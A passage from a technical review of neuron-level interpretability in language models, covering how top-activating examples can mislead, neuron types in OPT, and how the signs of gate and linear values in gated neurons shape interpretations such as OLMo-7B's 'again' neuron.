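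On the Quora questions, the top examples for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. On the question-answering passages, they described dated events, such as a pilot ramming a bomber in 1940. On the novels, they described characters taking a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. A researcher with only one of these corpora could have confidently described the neuron in a way that failed on the other two.

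To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Some sets held the top examples for a randomly chosen neuron. Others held the top examples for a random direction, ranked by their dot product with a random vector. The rest held random sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether it held top examples or random sentences.

| Sentences shown | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
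|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Across the four corpora, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, so a clear pattern in the top examples is not evidence that the model uses that neuron as a unit. The comparison is imprecise, though. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, the paper gives no confidence intervals, and with so few sets the true rates could differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction. The result is also less surprising for these units than it would be for MLP neurons, because BERT's final vector comes from the residual stream, which lacks the preferred axes of an MLP layer. MLP neurons might therefore do better than random directions in the same test.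 The dependence on the corpus is a problem for both kinds of unit.

### Why almost any direction seems to mean something

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's sentence vectors. The four corpora occupy different regions of the vector space, and a linear classifier could identify which corpus a sentence came from with high accuracy. Within each region, similar sentences have nearby vectors. The sentences furthest along any given direction are therefore often close together and similar to each other.

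Suppose each sentence vector has only two numbers, and the neuron's activation is the first. In the Quora corpus, questions about songs lie near $(2, 8)$ and questions about maths near $(1, 7)$. In Wikipedia, sentences about battles lie near $(2, -6)$ and census figures near $(1, -7)$. The neuron's top examples are all about songs on Quora and battles on Wikipedia, but the neuron doesn't distinguish songs from battles, since its value is about 2 for both. Ranking the sentences by the sum of the two numbers, which is a different direction, would also put songs first on Quora and battles first on Wikipedia.

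To test this account, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the distances between a direction's top examples with the distances from those examples to their nearest neighbours in the full space. The two sets of distances overlapped more when annotators had found a pattern (an average score of 0.026) than when they had not (0.010). This suggests that the patterns came largely from local clusters of similar sentences.

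A few unusual sentences also appeared in the top ten for many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was there for 56 of the 768 neurons. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places, but the illusion remained when the researchers left them out. Some of the patterns may also have depended on the annotator, since the one who reported the most patterns per direction found almost three times as many as the one who reported the fewest.

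Some neurons did track something consistently across the whole space, but top examples alone were not enough to show this. The researchers divided each neuron's activations into fifths and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each fifth. Within a single corpus, the token's frequency rose or fell steadily from the lowest fifth to the highest in 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs, or about 17 tokens per neuron, did so in all four corpora, though this is still far more than chance would produce in all four. The tokens that showed this pattern with the most neurons were mainly common words such as "can", "is" and "was".

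### Dead, n-gram and positional neurons in OPT

Researchers can also classify neurons by everything that activates them. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) did this for OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The study is now mainly of historical interest because OPT uses the ReLU function. With ReLU, inactive neurons output exactly zero, so Voita and colleagues only had to record whether each neuron was active on each token.

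| Type | Definition | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | Never active on a varied collection of over 20 million tokens | More than 70% of neurons in some layers of the 66B model |
| Token detector | One to five tokens account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations, and it is active at least 95% of the time each of them appears | 5,351 neurons in the 66B model |
| Positional | Whether the neuron is active depends strongly on the token's position in the text | Ten neurons in the second layer of the 125M model cover all positions between them |

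A top list omits weak activations and cases where the token appears but the neuron does not activate. The definition of a token detector accounts for both. In the 66B model, only roughly 0.2% of the approximately 2.4 million neurons meet it. Most of these detectors respond to variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". Together they detect more than 10,000 tokens, and detectors in different layers mostly respond to different tokens. Voita and colleagues found similar trends for sequences of two and three tokens (n-grams), with more specialised neurons in larger models.

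For positional neurons, they measured how much a token's position reveals about whether the neuron is active:

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p\log\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right]$$

Here $f_p$ is how often the neuron is active at position $p$, $f$ is how often it is active overall, and $T$ is the length of the text, 2,048 tokens. With natural logarithms, $I$ is zero if the neuron is equally active at every position and 0.69 if it is always active in the first half of a text and never in the second. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as positional if $I$ exceeded 0.05. This threshold is low, since a neuron active on 66% of tokens in the first half and 34% in the second would just exceed it. The strongest cases were much clearer, and their activity varied with position in the same way on Wikipedia articles, maths problems and code.

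A neuron counted as dead may respond to something too rare to appear in 20 million tokens. All the dead neurons were in the first half of their model, and the 350M model had none. Voita and colleagues suspect this is because the 350M model rescales the residual stream after each attention and MLP block, while the others rescale it before. The categories are also hard to apply to newer models. Gated neurons use smooth functions and are almost never exactly zero, so a researcher has to choose a threshold before calling one active or dead.

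### Drawing better samples

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis on several corpora. Repeating it on a new sample from the same corpus also helps, because it shows how much of the difference between corpora may be sampling noise. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) ranked SAE features by how well automatically written descriptions predicted their activations. By one measure, the top ten features on the Pile and on C4, two general collections of web text, overlapped less than chance would predict. But on three of the four measures, the top ten also changed almost completely when the researchers drew a new random sample from the same corpus.

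Another remedy is to include examples from across the activation range. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) gave a language model 40 short excerpts for each SAE feature and asked it for a description. Descriptions based on the top examples were concise but often failed on weaker activations. Those based on a random sample of activating texts covered more of the range but sometimes described the strongest examples less well. Sampling from every tenth of the range could make the description too vague to be useful. The best sample therefore depends on whether the description is meant to cover the neuron's strongest activations or its usual behaviour.

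Researchers can also write texts designed to prove a description wrong. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses a language model to do this for features that seem to detect reasoning. The model writes passages that contain the suspected trigger words but no reasoning, and it paraphrases passages that do contain reasoning. If the feature activates on the first kind of passage but not the second, it probably detects the wording rather than the reasoning.

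Artificial texts are a poor basis for writing the description. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), descriptions based on texts generated to activate an SAE feature fitted 38% of new activating texts, compared with 71% for descriptions based on texts from a corpus.

### Clustering the examples

If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, a single description will either leave some out or become vague. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) therefore groups the texts before describing them. The method takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, converts each into a vector with a separate embedding model, and sorts them into five clusters. A language model then describes each cluster from its 20 strongest excerpts. OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's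 descriptions of it included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

To test each description, the researchers had the model that wrote it generate ten matching texts, then checked whether the neuron was more active on these than on random texts. For GPT-2 XL, the best of a neuron's five descriptions had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.64 for an older method that writes one description per neuron. Some of this gain comes from picking the best of five, since the best description still reached 0.68 when the clusters contained random sentences. The average over all five was only 0.65, so the other four averaged about 0.60. Clustering usually found one good description, but it gave much weaker evidence that a neuron had five meanings. Weak activations added little, since descriptions based on the lowest quarter of the activation range reached 0.69 at best, about the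 same as with random sentences.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) clusters pieces of written descriptions instead of the texts. GPT-4o reads a neuron's top examples and writes several broad descriptions, which it then splits into statements with one condition each. An embedding model and a clustering algorithm group similar statements, and the statement nearest the centre of each group becomes that group's description. GPT-4o then revises each description for up to five rounds, writing eight candidates per round. A separate model predicts the neuron's activations from each candidate, and the method selects the candidate whose predictions correlate best with the real activations.

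Liu and colleagues tested this on four layers in each of three models, using the 200 most frequently active neurons per layer. Revision raised the average correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B. Both versions used clustering, so the gain comes from revision rather than clustering, though part of it may be luck if the final scores come from the same texts used to choose the winning candidate.

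The paper's examples show why clustering descriptions is riskier than clustering texts. For one Llama neuron, the first broad description was about calculation, with trigger words such as "Calculate" and "Compute". All six final descriptions are about symbols, comments or errors in code, and none mentions calculation. Another neuron received three descriptions: the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for particular institutions or events, and the names of any towns anywhere. The third includes the second and nearly all of the first, so the neuron may have only one meaning, described at three levels of detail.

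## Separating activations by sign in gated neurons

Most current models use gated neurons, which compute two numbers on every token. The signs of these numbers divide the tokens into four groups. Sorting a neuron's top examples into these groups is simpler than clustering them by topic, and researchers can do it first. A pattern that is clear in one group can be hard to see in a list that mixes them.

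*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) traces the gated design to a 2017 paper on convolutional networks. In 2020, Noam Shazeer tried several gated versions of the transformer's MLP layer and found that they outperformed the ungated layer. One of them, SwiGLU, is now standard in open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. Google's Gemma models use a similar version called GEGLU.

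### The four sign combinations

An ordinary neuron has one vector of input weights. A gated neuron has two, and it computes its activation $a$ from the residual stream $x$ as follows:

$$x_{\text{gate}} = w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x, \qquad x_{\text{in}} = w_{\text{in}}\cdot x, \qquad a = \mathrm{Swish}(x_{\text{gate}})\,x_{\text{in}}$$

$$\mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

As in an ordinary neuron, the contribution to the residual stream is $a\,w_{\text{out}}$. GEGLU replaces Swish with GELU and is otherwise the same. Since the linear value $x_{\text{in}}$ can have either sign, so can the activation:

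| Gate value | Linear value | Activation | Typical size | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive | Can be large | 2 and 3 give 5.28 |
| Positive | Negative | Negative | Can be large | 2 and −3 give −5.28 |
| Negative | Positive | Negative | Small | −2 and 3 give −0.72 |
| Negative | Negative | Positive | Small | −2 and −3 give 0.72 |

The small values come from the shape of Swish. For large positive inputs, Swish is almost equal to its input. For large negative inputs, it is almost zero, which practically switches the neuron off. In between, it dips to a minimum of about −0.28, at an input of about −1.28. A negative gate value therefore multiplies the linear value by at most 0.28 in size, while a positive one has no upper limit. With the same linear value, a positive gate value $z$ gives an activation $e^z$ times as large in size as $-z$ does, which is 7.4 times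 for a gate value of 2 and 148 times for 5. Among negative gate values, only those between about −0.34 and −3 give a multiplier of at least half the maximum size. GELU has a shallower minimum, about −0.17.

This asymmetry determines which texts appear in a list of top examples. Suppose a researcher keeps the 16 texts with the largest positive activations, and the 16th has an activation of 3. A token with a gate value of 2 enters the list if its linear value is above 1.7. A token with a negative gate value needs a linear value below −10.8, even at the most favorable negative gate value, −1.28. Tokens with two positive values will therefore usually fill the list, even if tokens with two negative values are frequent and have much in common.

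A small activation can still change which token the model predicts next. If "again" and "more" have almost equal scores, a small push towards "again" can put it ahead.

### The "again" neuron

Gerstner and Schütze released GLUScope in February 2026 to make such cases visible. Earlier browsing tools, such as Neuroscope, list a neuron's strongest activations without regard to the gate. GLUScope lists top examples separately for each sign combination and shows how often each combination occurs. Within each combination, it also ranks texts by the gate value, the gate value after Swish, and the linear value, so each neuron's page has 16 lists. Recording all 352,256 neurons in OLMo-7B took about five days on one GPU. The website shows only a few of them because nobody could read that many pages.

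Their main example is neuron 31.9634, which is neuron 9634 in the model's last layer (layer 31, counting from zero). Its output weights point in nearly the same direction as the unembedding vector for "again", so a positive activation raises the score of "again" and a negative one lowers it. Both of its input vectors point in roughly the opposite direction. Because the two input vectors are similar, Gerstner and Schütze expected the gate value and the linear value to have the same sign most of the time, which would make most activations positive.

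The recorded activations were different:

| Gate value | Linear value | Share of tokens | Effect on "again" | Strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | 67.7% | Lowers its score | The next token is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| Negative | Negative | 17.34% | Raises its score | "again" is often the next token, or at least a plausible one |
| Positive | Positive | Part of the remaining 15% | Raises its score | No obvious pattern |
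| Negative | Positive | Part of the remaining 15% | Lowers its score | No obvious pattern |

The clear "again" pattern appears only where both values are negative. A typical example is the token "once" in "once again". But these activations never exceed 1.58, while the neuron's extremes are 3.48 (both values positive) and −5.12 (positive gate value, negative linear value). The activation of 3.48 is on "door", followed by "often", and the next strongest is on the end of "volcanoes", followed by "body". A researcher who looked only at the largest positive and negative activations would see the puzzling examples and the adverbs, but miss the pattern that matches the output weights.

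Because Swish is bounded for negative inputs, the activation can reach 1.58 with a negative gate value only if the linear value is at least about 5.7 in size. With a gate value of +1.28 instead of −1.28, the same linear value would give an activation of 5.7 in size, larger than any the neuron produced in 20 million tokens.

The signs also suggest what the neuron does. Two negative values mean that the residual stream already leans towards "again". Their product is positive, so the neuron adds more of that direction. If the stream leaned very strongly towards "again", the gate value would be strongly negative and the neuron would add almost nothing. So the boost is largest when "again" is plausible but not yet certain, which fits Gerstner and Schütze's observation that "again" already ranks high in these cases.

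The more common adverb cases are harder to explain. In these cases, the gate value counts against "again" and the linear value counts in its favour, and the neuron lowers its score. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that this may keep "again" from competing with similar words such as "meanwhile". When both values count against "again", the neuron raises its score for no apparent reason. They suspect that superposition sometimes makes the stream point away from "again" by accident, and that the neuron corrects this.

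Splitting the examples into four lists also makes it more likely that at least one will show a pattern by chance. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' experiment with BERT, both annotators found a pattern in 14% of sets of random sentences. At that rate, at least one of four independent, meaningless lists would show a pattern about 45% of the time. The "again" pattern is more convincing than this suggests because it matches a word that Gerstner and Schütze had already read from the output weights, but the adverb pattern has no such support.

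### A fixed convention for signs

Neuron 31.9634 also appears in an earlier paper, where its activations have the opposite signs. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give its extremes as 5.12 and −3.48 and describe the "again" cases as weak negative activations. Its output weights there point away from "again". Both papers are right, because reversing the signs of $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ together changes nothing in the model:

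$$\mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(-w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)\,(-w_{\text{out}}) = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)\,w_{\text{out}}$$

In the 2025 version, an activation of −1.58 multiplies a vector that points away from "again", while in the 2026 version, an activation of 1.58 multiplies a vector that points towards it. Both add the same vector to the residual stream.

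Reversing $w_{\text{gate}}$, by contrast, would turn open gates into nearly closed ones, so the sign of the gate value has a fixed meaning. The sign of the linear value, and so of the activation, is set by chance during training. Statements such as "this neuron is mostly negative" or "these two neurons have opposite signs" are therefore meaningful only under a sign convention. A researcher who looks for a copy of a gated neuron in a second model by checking only for positive correlations will miss a copy whose sign is reversed, as with the sentiment unit in the retrained networks.

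One possible convention is to reverse $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ wherever the gate and linear vectors point in broadly opposite directions. The GLUScope version of the "again" neuron follows this rule, but the 2025 version does not. However, in all 12 models Gerstner and Schütze examined in 2025, most neurons' gate and linear vectors are close to perpendicular. The cosine for one of their case studies is −0.03, so a slight change in the weights, such as from fine-tuning, could reverse the neuron's label. For neurons that clearly raise or lower the scores of a few tokens, it makes more sense to let a positive activation mean that those scores rise. Either convention works if researchers apply it to every neuron before comparing them.

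The sign of the gate value also affects how to interpret the input weights. Raising the linear value by 1 changes the activation by $\mathrm{Swish}(x_{\text{gate}})$, so moving the residual stream along $w_{\text{in}}$ raises the activation when the gate value is positive and lowers it when the gate value is negative. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) point out in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* that if a gated neuron's gate is usually closed, its average response can therefore have the opposite sign to the one expected from its weights.

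### The other five case studies

The "again" neuron was one of six case studies in the 2025 paper, all from OLMo-7B. The table gives all six with a common sign convention, in which a positive activation raises the score of the tokens in the second column:

| Neuron | Tokens | Largest positive activation | Largest negative activation | Token with the strongest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4737 | "review" | 13.75 | −2.25 | The line break after a description of an e-book |
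| 28.9766 | "well" | 18.63 | −3.66 | "Oh", in "Oh, well" |
| 31.9634 | "again" | 3.48 | −5.12 | The end of a sentence, before "Meanwhile" |
| 29.10900 | "these" | 12.79 | −2.18 | The end of "at the drop of a hat" |
| 30.10972 | "when" | 6.14 | −2.67 | "at", followed by "as soon as" |
| 29.4180 | "there" | 14.41 | −2.31 | "or", in "here or there" |

The "review", "well" and "there" neurons are easy to interpret because the text goes on to use each neuron's word. The "these" neuron responds when the residual stream points towards words such as "today" and "nowadays" but away from "these". Gerstner and Schütze link this to the phrase "these days", which the text didn't use but which would have fitted the sentence about fast-changing social media tools.

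Badly rewritten web pages may partly explain the "when" neuron. Its strongest example reads "puts you on multiple webpages at as soon as". In many of its other strong examples, the activation is also on "at", where the text should say "at once". Gerstner and Schütze suspect that software had replaced "once" with synonyms such as "as soon as" and "when", and that the model learned from such pages.

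With this convention, the strongest activation raises the score of the neuron's own tokens in five of the six cases. The exception is the "again" neuron, which is also the only one with a reported pattern at negative gate values. For most of the others, Gerstner and Schütze described only the side with the larger activations, so the smaller activations may have patterns that they didn't report.

All six neurons have unusually clear output weights because Gerstner and Schütze chose them that way. They considered only the 1,729 of the model's 352,256 neurons whose output weights strongly favour or oppose a small set of tokens. They then took one neuron from each of six classes, which are defined by how a neuron's input and output weights relate. In five classes, they chose the neuron whose output weights had the most extreme outliers among the tokens (the highest kurtosis). In the sixth, they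 chose the clearest of the neurons that seemed to suppress tokens. All six are in the last four layers, where such neurons are most common.

Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that selecting neurons this way invites a charge of cherry-picking, and that their readings may not carry over to polysemantic neurons or to earlier layers. The clear outputs are not a finding, because the neurons were selected to have them. But the selection did not guarantee that the texts activating each neuron would make sense of its output, so that match is evidence about these six neurons, though it doesn't establish how common such matches are.

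### What the "again" case supports

The weakest of the six claims one can make about a neuron is that it activates on X in a sample of texts. The "again" case supports this claim with a qualification. When both values are negative, the neuron's strongest activations tend to occur where "again" would fit. The claim would be misleading if it left out the signs, because the neuron's largest activations overall occur elsewhere.

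The case does not show that the neuron responds to little besides places where "again" would fit. Both values are negative on about 3.5 million of the 20 million tokens, but the examples for this combination cover at most 16 texts. Gerstner and Schütze don't report how often the neuron fails to respond where "again" would fit, or what it does at typical activations. The other sign combinations occur on more than four-fifths of the tokens, and the only pattern found in them involves different words.

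The evidence for a causal claim is partial. Since the neuron is in the last layer, no later layer can cancel its output, so its direct effect on the score of "again" follows from the weights, apart from a final rescaling step. But Gerstner and Schütze ran no ablation to test whether this effect ever changes the word the model predicts. The case doesn't support the three remaining claims, because it doesn't show that this neuron alone is responsible for "again", and a neuron chosen for its clarity in one model is not evidence about other neurons or models.

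One neuron with a meaningful pattern at negative gate values is enough to refute the general assumption that the small negative outputs of Swish and GELU can safely be ignored. Many researchers have paid little attention to these outputs and treated both functions as smooth versions of ReLU. For groups of neurons, *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that removing only the negative values can harm a model's grammar.

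### Separate descriptions for positive and negative activations

Splitting activations in two is more common than splitting them in four. In October 2024, the research organisation Transluce published descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected the examples that produced each neuron's most positive and most negative activations, and had a language model describe the two sets separately.

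Choi and colleagues report that a neuron's positive and negative sides are often related. One neuron's most negative activations are on mentions of places in the north-western United States, such as Portland and Puget Sound. Its most positive ones include a beer list that mentions the east coast and a timestamp in US Eastern Time. They label the neuron "West/East coast". But another of the positive examples is about skiing in the eastern Sierra in California, so the word "eastern" may matter more than the coast. The choice of which side is positive is arbitrary here too.

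The gate may explain why a neuron's positive and negative activations are related. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that strong activations of gated neurons fall mainly into two groups. Both groups have positive gate values, and they differ only in the sign of the linear value. In both, the neuron responds mainly to the direction of its gate weights. The gate might therefore select a general topic, such as American regions, while the sign of the linear value distinguishes two sides of that topic.

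Later work treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron as separate units. When Arora and colleagues list the neurons behind a behaviour, they label each with a plus or a minus. One entry is the negative side of neuron 4787 in layer 31, whose description is about Arabic grammatical forms. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tested 175 concepts on single tokens and found that the sign of a neuron's activation carries information about them even when its size is ignored, although that sign is the product of two other signs.

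A two-way split would still have missed the "again" pattern, because it puts tokens where both values are negative on the same list as tokens where both are positive, and the positive ones take the top places. Choi and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that a behaviour they wanted to explain sometimes depended on activations too weak to reach the lists the descriptions were based on.

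How much the gate's sign matters depends on whether researchers are studying strong activations or typical ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski say that negative gate values are uncommon in most neurons, and Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, chose to analyse gate weights partly because gate activations are mostly positive. But *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) measured gate values on text in seven languages and found that only about 25% were positive. The first two statements may hold mainly for strong activations. On ordinary text, most neurons seem to have negative gate values most of the time. A two-way split may be enough for a quick survey of strong activations, but a claim about a neuron's usual behaviour also requires the gate's sign.

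### A speech-verb neuron in a sparse model

The negative side can also be informative in a neuron without a gate. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) studies small models whose training forces most weights to exactly zero. In one model, trained on simple stories, about 98% of the weights are zero, and neuron 2461 in layer 1 has 86 non-zero input weights, few enough to examine individually.

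Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim looked at the neuron's value before it passes through GELU, which averages −2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.1. The highest values, from 3.5 to 3.9, fall on speech verbs such as "announced", "whispered" and "said". The lowest, from −7.2 to −6.4, fall mainly on "is" and "are". Someone who looked only at the positive side would label the neuron a "speech-verb detector" and miss the words that push its value far below average.

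But the two sides affect the output very differently. GELU leaves 3.7 almost unchanged but turns the average of −2.0 into −0.05 and −7 into practically zero. Moving from an average token to "said" therefore changes the neuron's activation by almost 4, while moving to "is" changes it by only about 0.05. The negative side shows what lowers the neuron's input but has almost no effect on later layers. In a gated neuron, by contrast, a large negative activation changes the residual stream as much as a positive one of the same size.

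To find out what drives the value, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 input weights with the strongest effects. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule describing those places. The rules fell into five groups:

| Group | Weights | Typical tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Activate on speech verbs | 6 | "said", "whispered", "shouted" |
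| Suppress on mental verbs | 3 | "thought", "believed" |
| Suppress on modal verbs | 1 | "would", "could" |
| Respond to punctuation | 7 | Commas and full stops between clauses |
| Respond to specific words or patterns | 3 | "as", "called out", verbs of physical action |

The suppressing weights suggest why the neuron can separate "said" from "thought", two verbs that appear in similar places in a story. A list of the neuron's top examples would contain "said" but would not show that some weights lower its activation on "thought".

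Some of the rules are weak. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested each rule by removing the weight everywhere and then restoring it only where the rule applied. Restoring the modal-verb weight this way undid 27% of the damage. They count the "as" weight among their strongest results, but restoring it undid 122%, and elsewhere in the paper they treat values above 100% as unreliable because such values arise when a weight's total effect is tiny.

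Their explanation for the low values on "is" and "are" is also indirect. They attribute much of the effect to the punctuation weights, because these verbs often come one or two tokens after a comma or full stop. But their test measures where removing a weight changes the model's predictions, which doesn't establish what lowers the neuron's value on these verbs. That value is a sum of 86 products and a constant, so adding up each weight's contribution on "is" and "are" would show directly how much the punctuation weights lower it.

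### Language neurons with negative values

Researchers who ignore sign can miss whole groups of neurons. The strongest evidence for this comes from work on language neurons, which respond differently to one language than to others. A common method called LAPE counts how often each neuron's gate value is positive in each language and selects the neurons whose rates differ most. It treats every negative value as inactivity.

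*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (September 2026) compares the full distributions instead. The researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B and SmolLM3 3B on Wikipedia text in seven languages and recorded each neuron's gate value after Swish. For each pair of languages $k$ and $k'$, they measured how far the two distributions of this value $v$ overlap:

$$S(k,k') = \int \min\big(p_k(v),\,p_{k'}(v)\big)\,dv$$

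The result is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. For each neuron, the method splits the seven languages into the two groups that overlap least. If one group contains a single language and the overlap is small enough, the neuron counts as specific to that language.

Of the English neurons found this way, 63% to 72% had a negative average on English text, so a method that counts positive values could not have found them. Swish never falls below −0.28, so these averages lie between −0.28 and 0, and differences between languages within that range must be small in absolute terms. Even so, replacing the English neurons' values in Llama with their average on the other six languages raised the model's loss on English Wikipedia text by 1.47. Doing the same with LAPE's English neurons caused no measurable damage.

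The comparison for English is somewhat uneven, because LAPE selected 61 neurons and the new method selected roughly 180 to 240, judging by the reported percentages. But this difference can't explain why the 61 had no effect. The researchers also ran a good control, shifting randomly chosen neurons from the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. Across the seven languages, this raised the loss by an average of 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons.

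A second experiment separated the English neurons by the sign of their average on English text. The researchers changed the neurons' values to steer Llama from English into each of the other six languages and from each of these into English. The table shows the average share of outputs in the intended language:

| English neurons used | Steering into English | Steering out of English |
|---|---|---|
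| LAPE's 61 neurons | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 68 neurons with a positive average | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| All neurons with a negative average | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| The top 68 neurons with a negative average | 0.43 | 0.76 |

Positive neurons were much better at steering into English, and negative ones at steering out of it. The last row shows that the larger number of negative neurons doesn't explain this. The researchers conclude that the two groups have distinct functions, with the negative neurons switching the model away from English. Some of them may have a simpler description. In one pattern the paper illustrates, a neuron has negative values on English and positive values on every other language. Such a neuron arguably detects languages other than English, so setting it to its usual value for those languages would push the model towards them. The test used only a language classifier, so it doesn't show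 whether the steered text made sense.

These results concern the gate value, but the activation that reaches the residual stream also includes the linear value. When the researchers used the activation both to select neurons and to intervene on them, the new method and LAPE both became less selective. They measured selectivity as the increase in loss on the target language divided by the increase on other languages. For Llama, this ratio fell from 273.7 to 97.2 with the new method and from 22.8 to 3.9 with LAPE. They attribute LAPE's drop to activations being positive about half the time in every language, which leaves little difference for it to detect.

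The lack of a sign convention probably also contributes. Suppose a neuron's activation is positive on 10% of English tokens and on 1% of tokens in every other language. LAPE would rate the neuron as strongly selective for English. Flipping the signs of $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ leaves the model unchanged, but the rates become 90% and 99%, and the measured selectivity almost disappears. LAPE can therefore select or reject the same neuron depending on a sign that has no effect on the model. The overlap measure doesn't have this problem, because the flip mirrors every language's distribution and leaves the overlaps unchanged.

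## Reading a neuron's weights and classifying whole models

Lists of top examples and counts of activations depend on the texts that researchers run through the model, but the weights do not. Comparing weights is also faster. For their 2025 paper, Gerstner and Schütze needed about 25 hours to record the strongest activations of every neuron in OLMo-7B, but less than a minute per model to compare the weights.

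### Vocabulary projection

The simplest way to read a neuron's weights is to multiply its output vector by the unembedding:

$$s = W_U\,w_{\mathrm{out}}$$

The result has one number for each token in the vocabulary, which is the change in that token's score when the neuron's activation is 1, ignoring later layers and the final rescaling step. For example, the toy neuron with output weights $(0, 0.5, -1)$ has a value of 0.5 for "good" and −1 for "bad". Researchers sort the tokens by this number and read both ends of the list. They can project the gate and linear vectors the same way to see which predictions in the residual stream the neuron responds to.

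The method works best in the last layers, because the model applies the unembedding only to the final residual stream. In early layers, projecting through the embedding matrix, which turns each input token into its starting vector, can give clearer lists. For example, neuron 6517 in layer 4 of OLMo-7B activates on "Ireland". Projecting its gate vector through the unembedding gives Irish and Celtic words, but the lists for its other two vectors are harder to read. With the embedding matrix, "Ireland" is among the top tokens for all three vectors.

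Oh and colleagues trained models of up to 405 million parameters and examined every neuron in the largest ones. Most neurons affected the scores indirectly, through neurons in later layers that receive their output. The few that changed the scores directly were mostly in the last layers.

### Prediction and suppression neurons

In their study of GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues sorted neurons by the shape of this list instead of reading each one. They used two statistics. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens have extreme values and the rest hardly differ:

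$$\mathrm{Kurt}(s) = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{t=1}^{V}\left(\frac{s_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

Here $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the values. Skew uses the third power instead of the fourth, so its sign shows which side the extreme values are on. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3 and a skew of 0.

Suppose a neuron raises the scores of 50 tokens out of 50,000 by 1 and doesn't change the others. Its kurtosis is about 998 and its skew about 32. If it lowers the same scores by 1 instead, the kurtosis is unchanged and the skew is about −32. Gurnee and colleagues call the first kind a prediction neuron and the second a suppression neuron. One prediction neuron in GPT-2 medium raises the scores of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. One suppression neuron lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening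 bracket. Gurnee and colleagues also describe partition neurons, which have high variance. These raise the scores of one large part of the vocabulary and lower the rest, for example separating tokens that begin with a space from tokens that don't.

Prediction neurons become common from about the middle of the network, and suppression neurons outnumber them at the very end. The pattern was nearly the same in five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different random seeds, and in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

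The projection doesn't show when a neuron is active, and guessing from the tokens it affects can go wrong. Suppression neurons, such as one that suppresses years, activate far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress than when it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues think they are active when such a token is plausible but not certain.

A neuron can also matter even when its projection is almost flat. The projection of neuron 945 in layer 23 of one GPT-2 medium model has the smallest variance of any neuron's in the model, but the neuron's weights are among the largest. It writes in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. This makes the residual stream vector longer, so the final rescaling step shrinks its other components and the next-token probabilities become more even.

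A gated neuron's output vector alone doesn't show whether the neuron predicts or suppresses a token, because its activation can be positive or negative. Gerstner and Schütze guessed the usual sign from the cosine between the gate and linear vectors, but warned that this guess is not very trustworthy. Their rule classifies the "again" neuron as a prediction neuron, although the neuron lowers the score of "again" on more than two-thirds of tokens.

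### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

Fewer than 1% of the neurons in OLMo-7B have a projection distinctive enough for any of these labels. To classify all of them, Gerstner and Schütze compared each neuron's reading vectors with its output vector. Their measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones:

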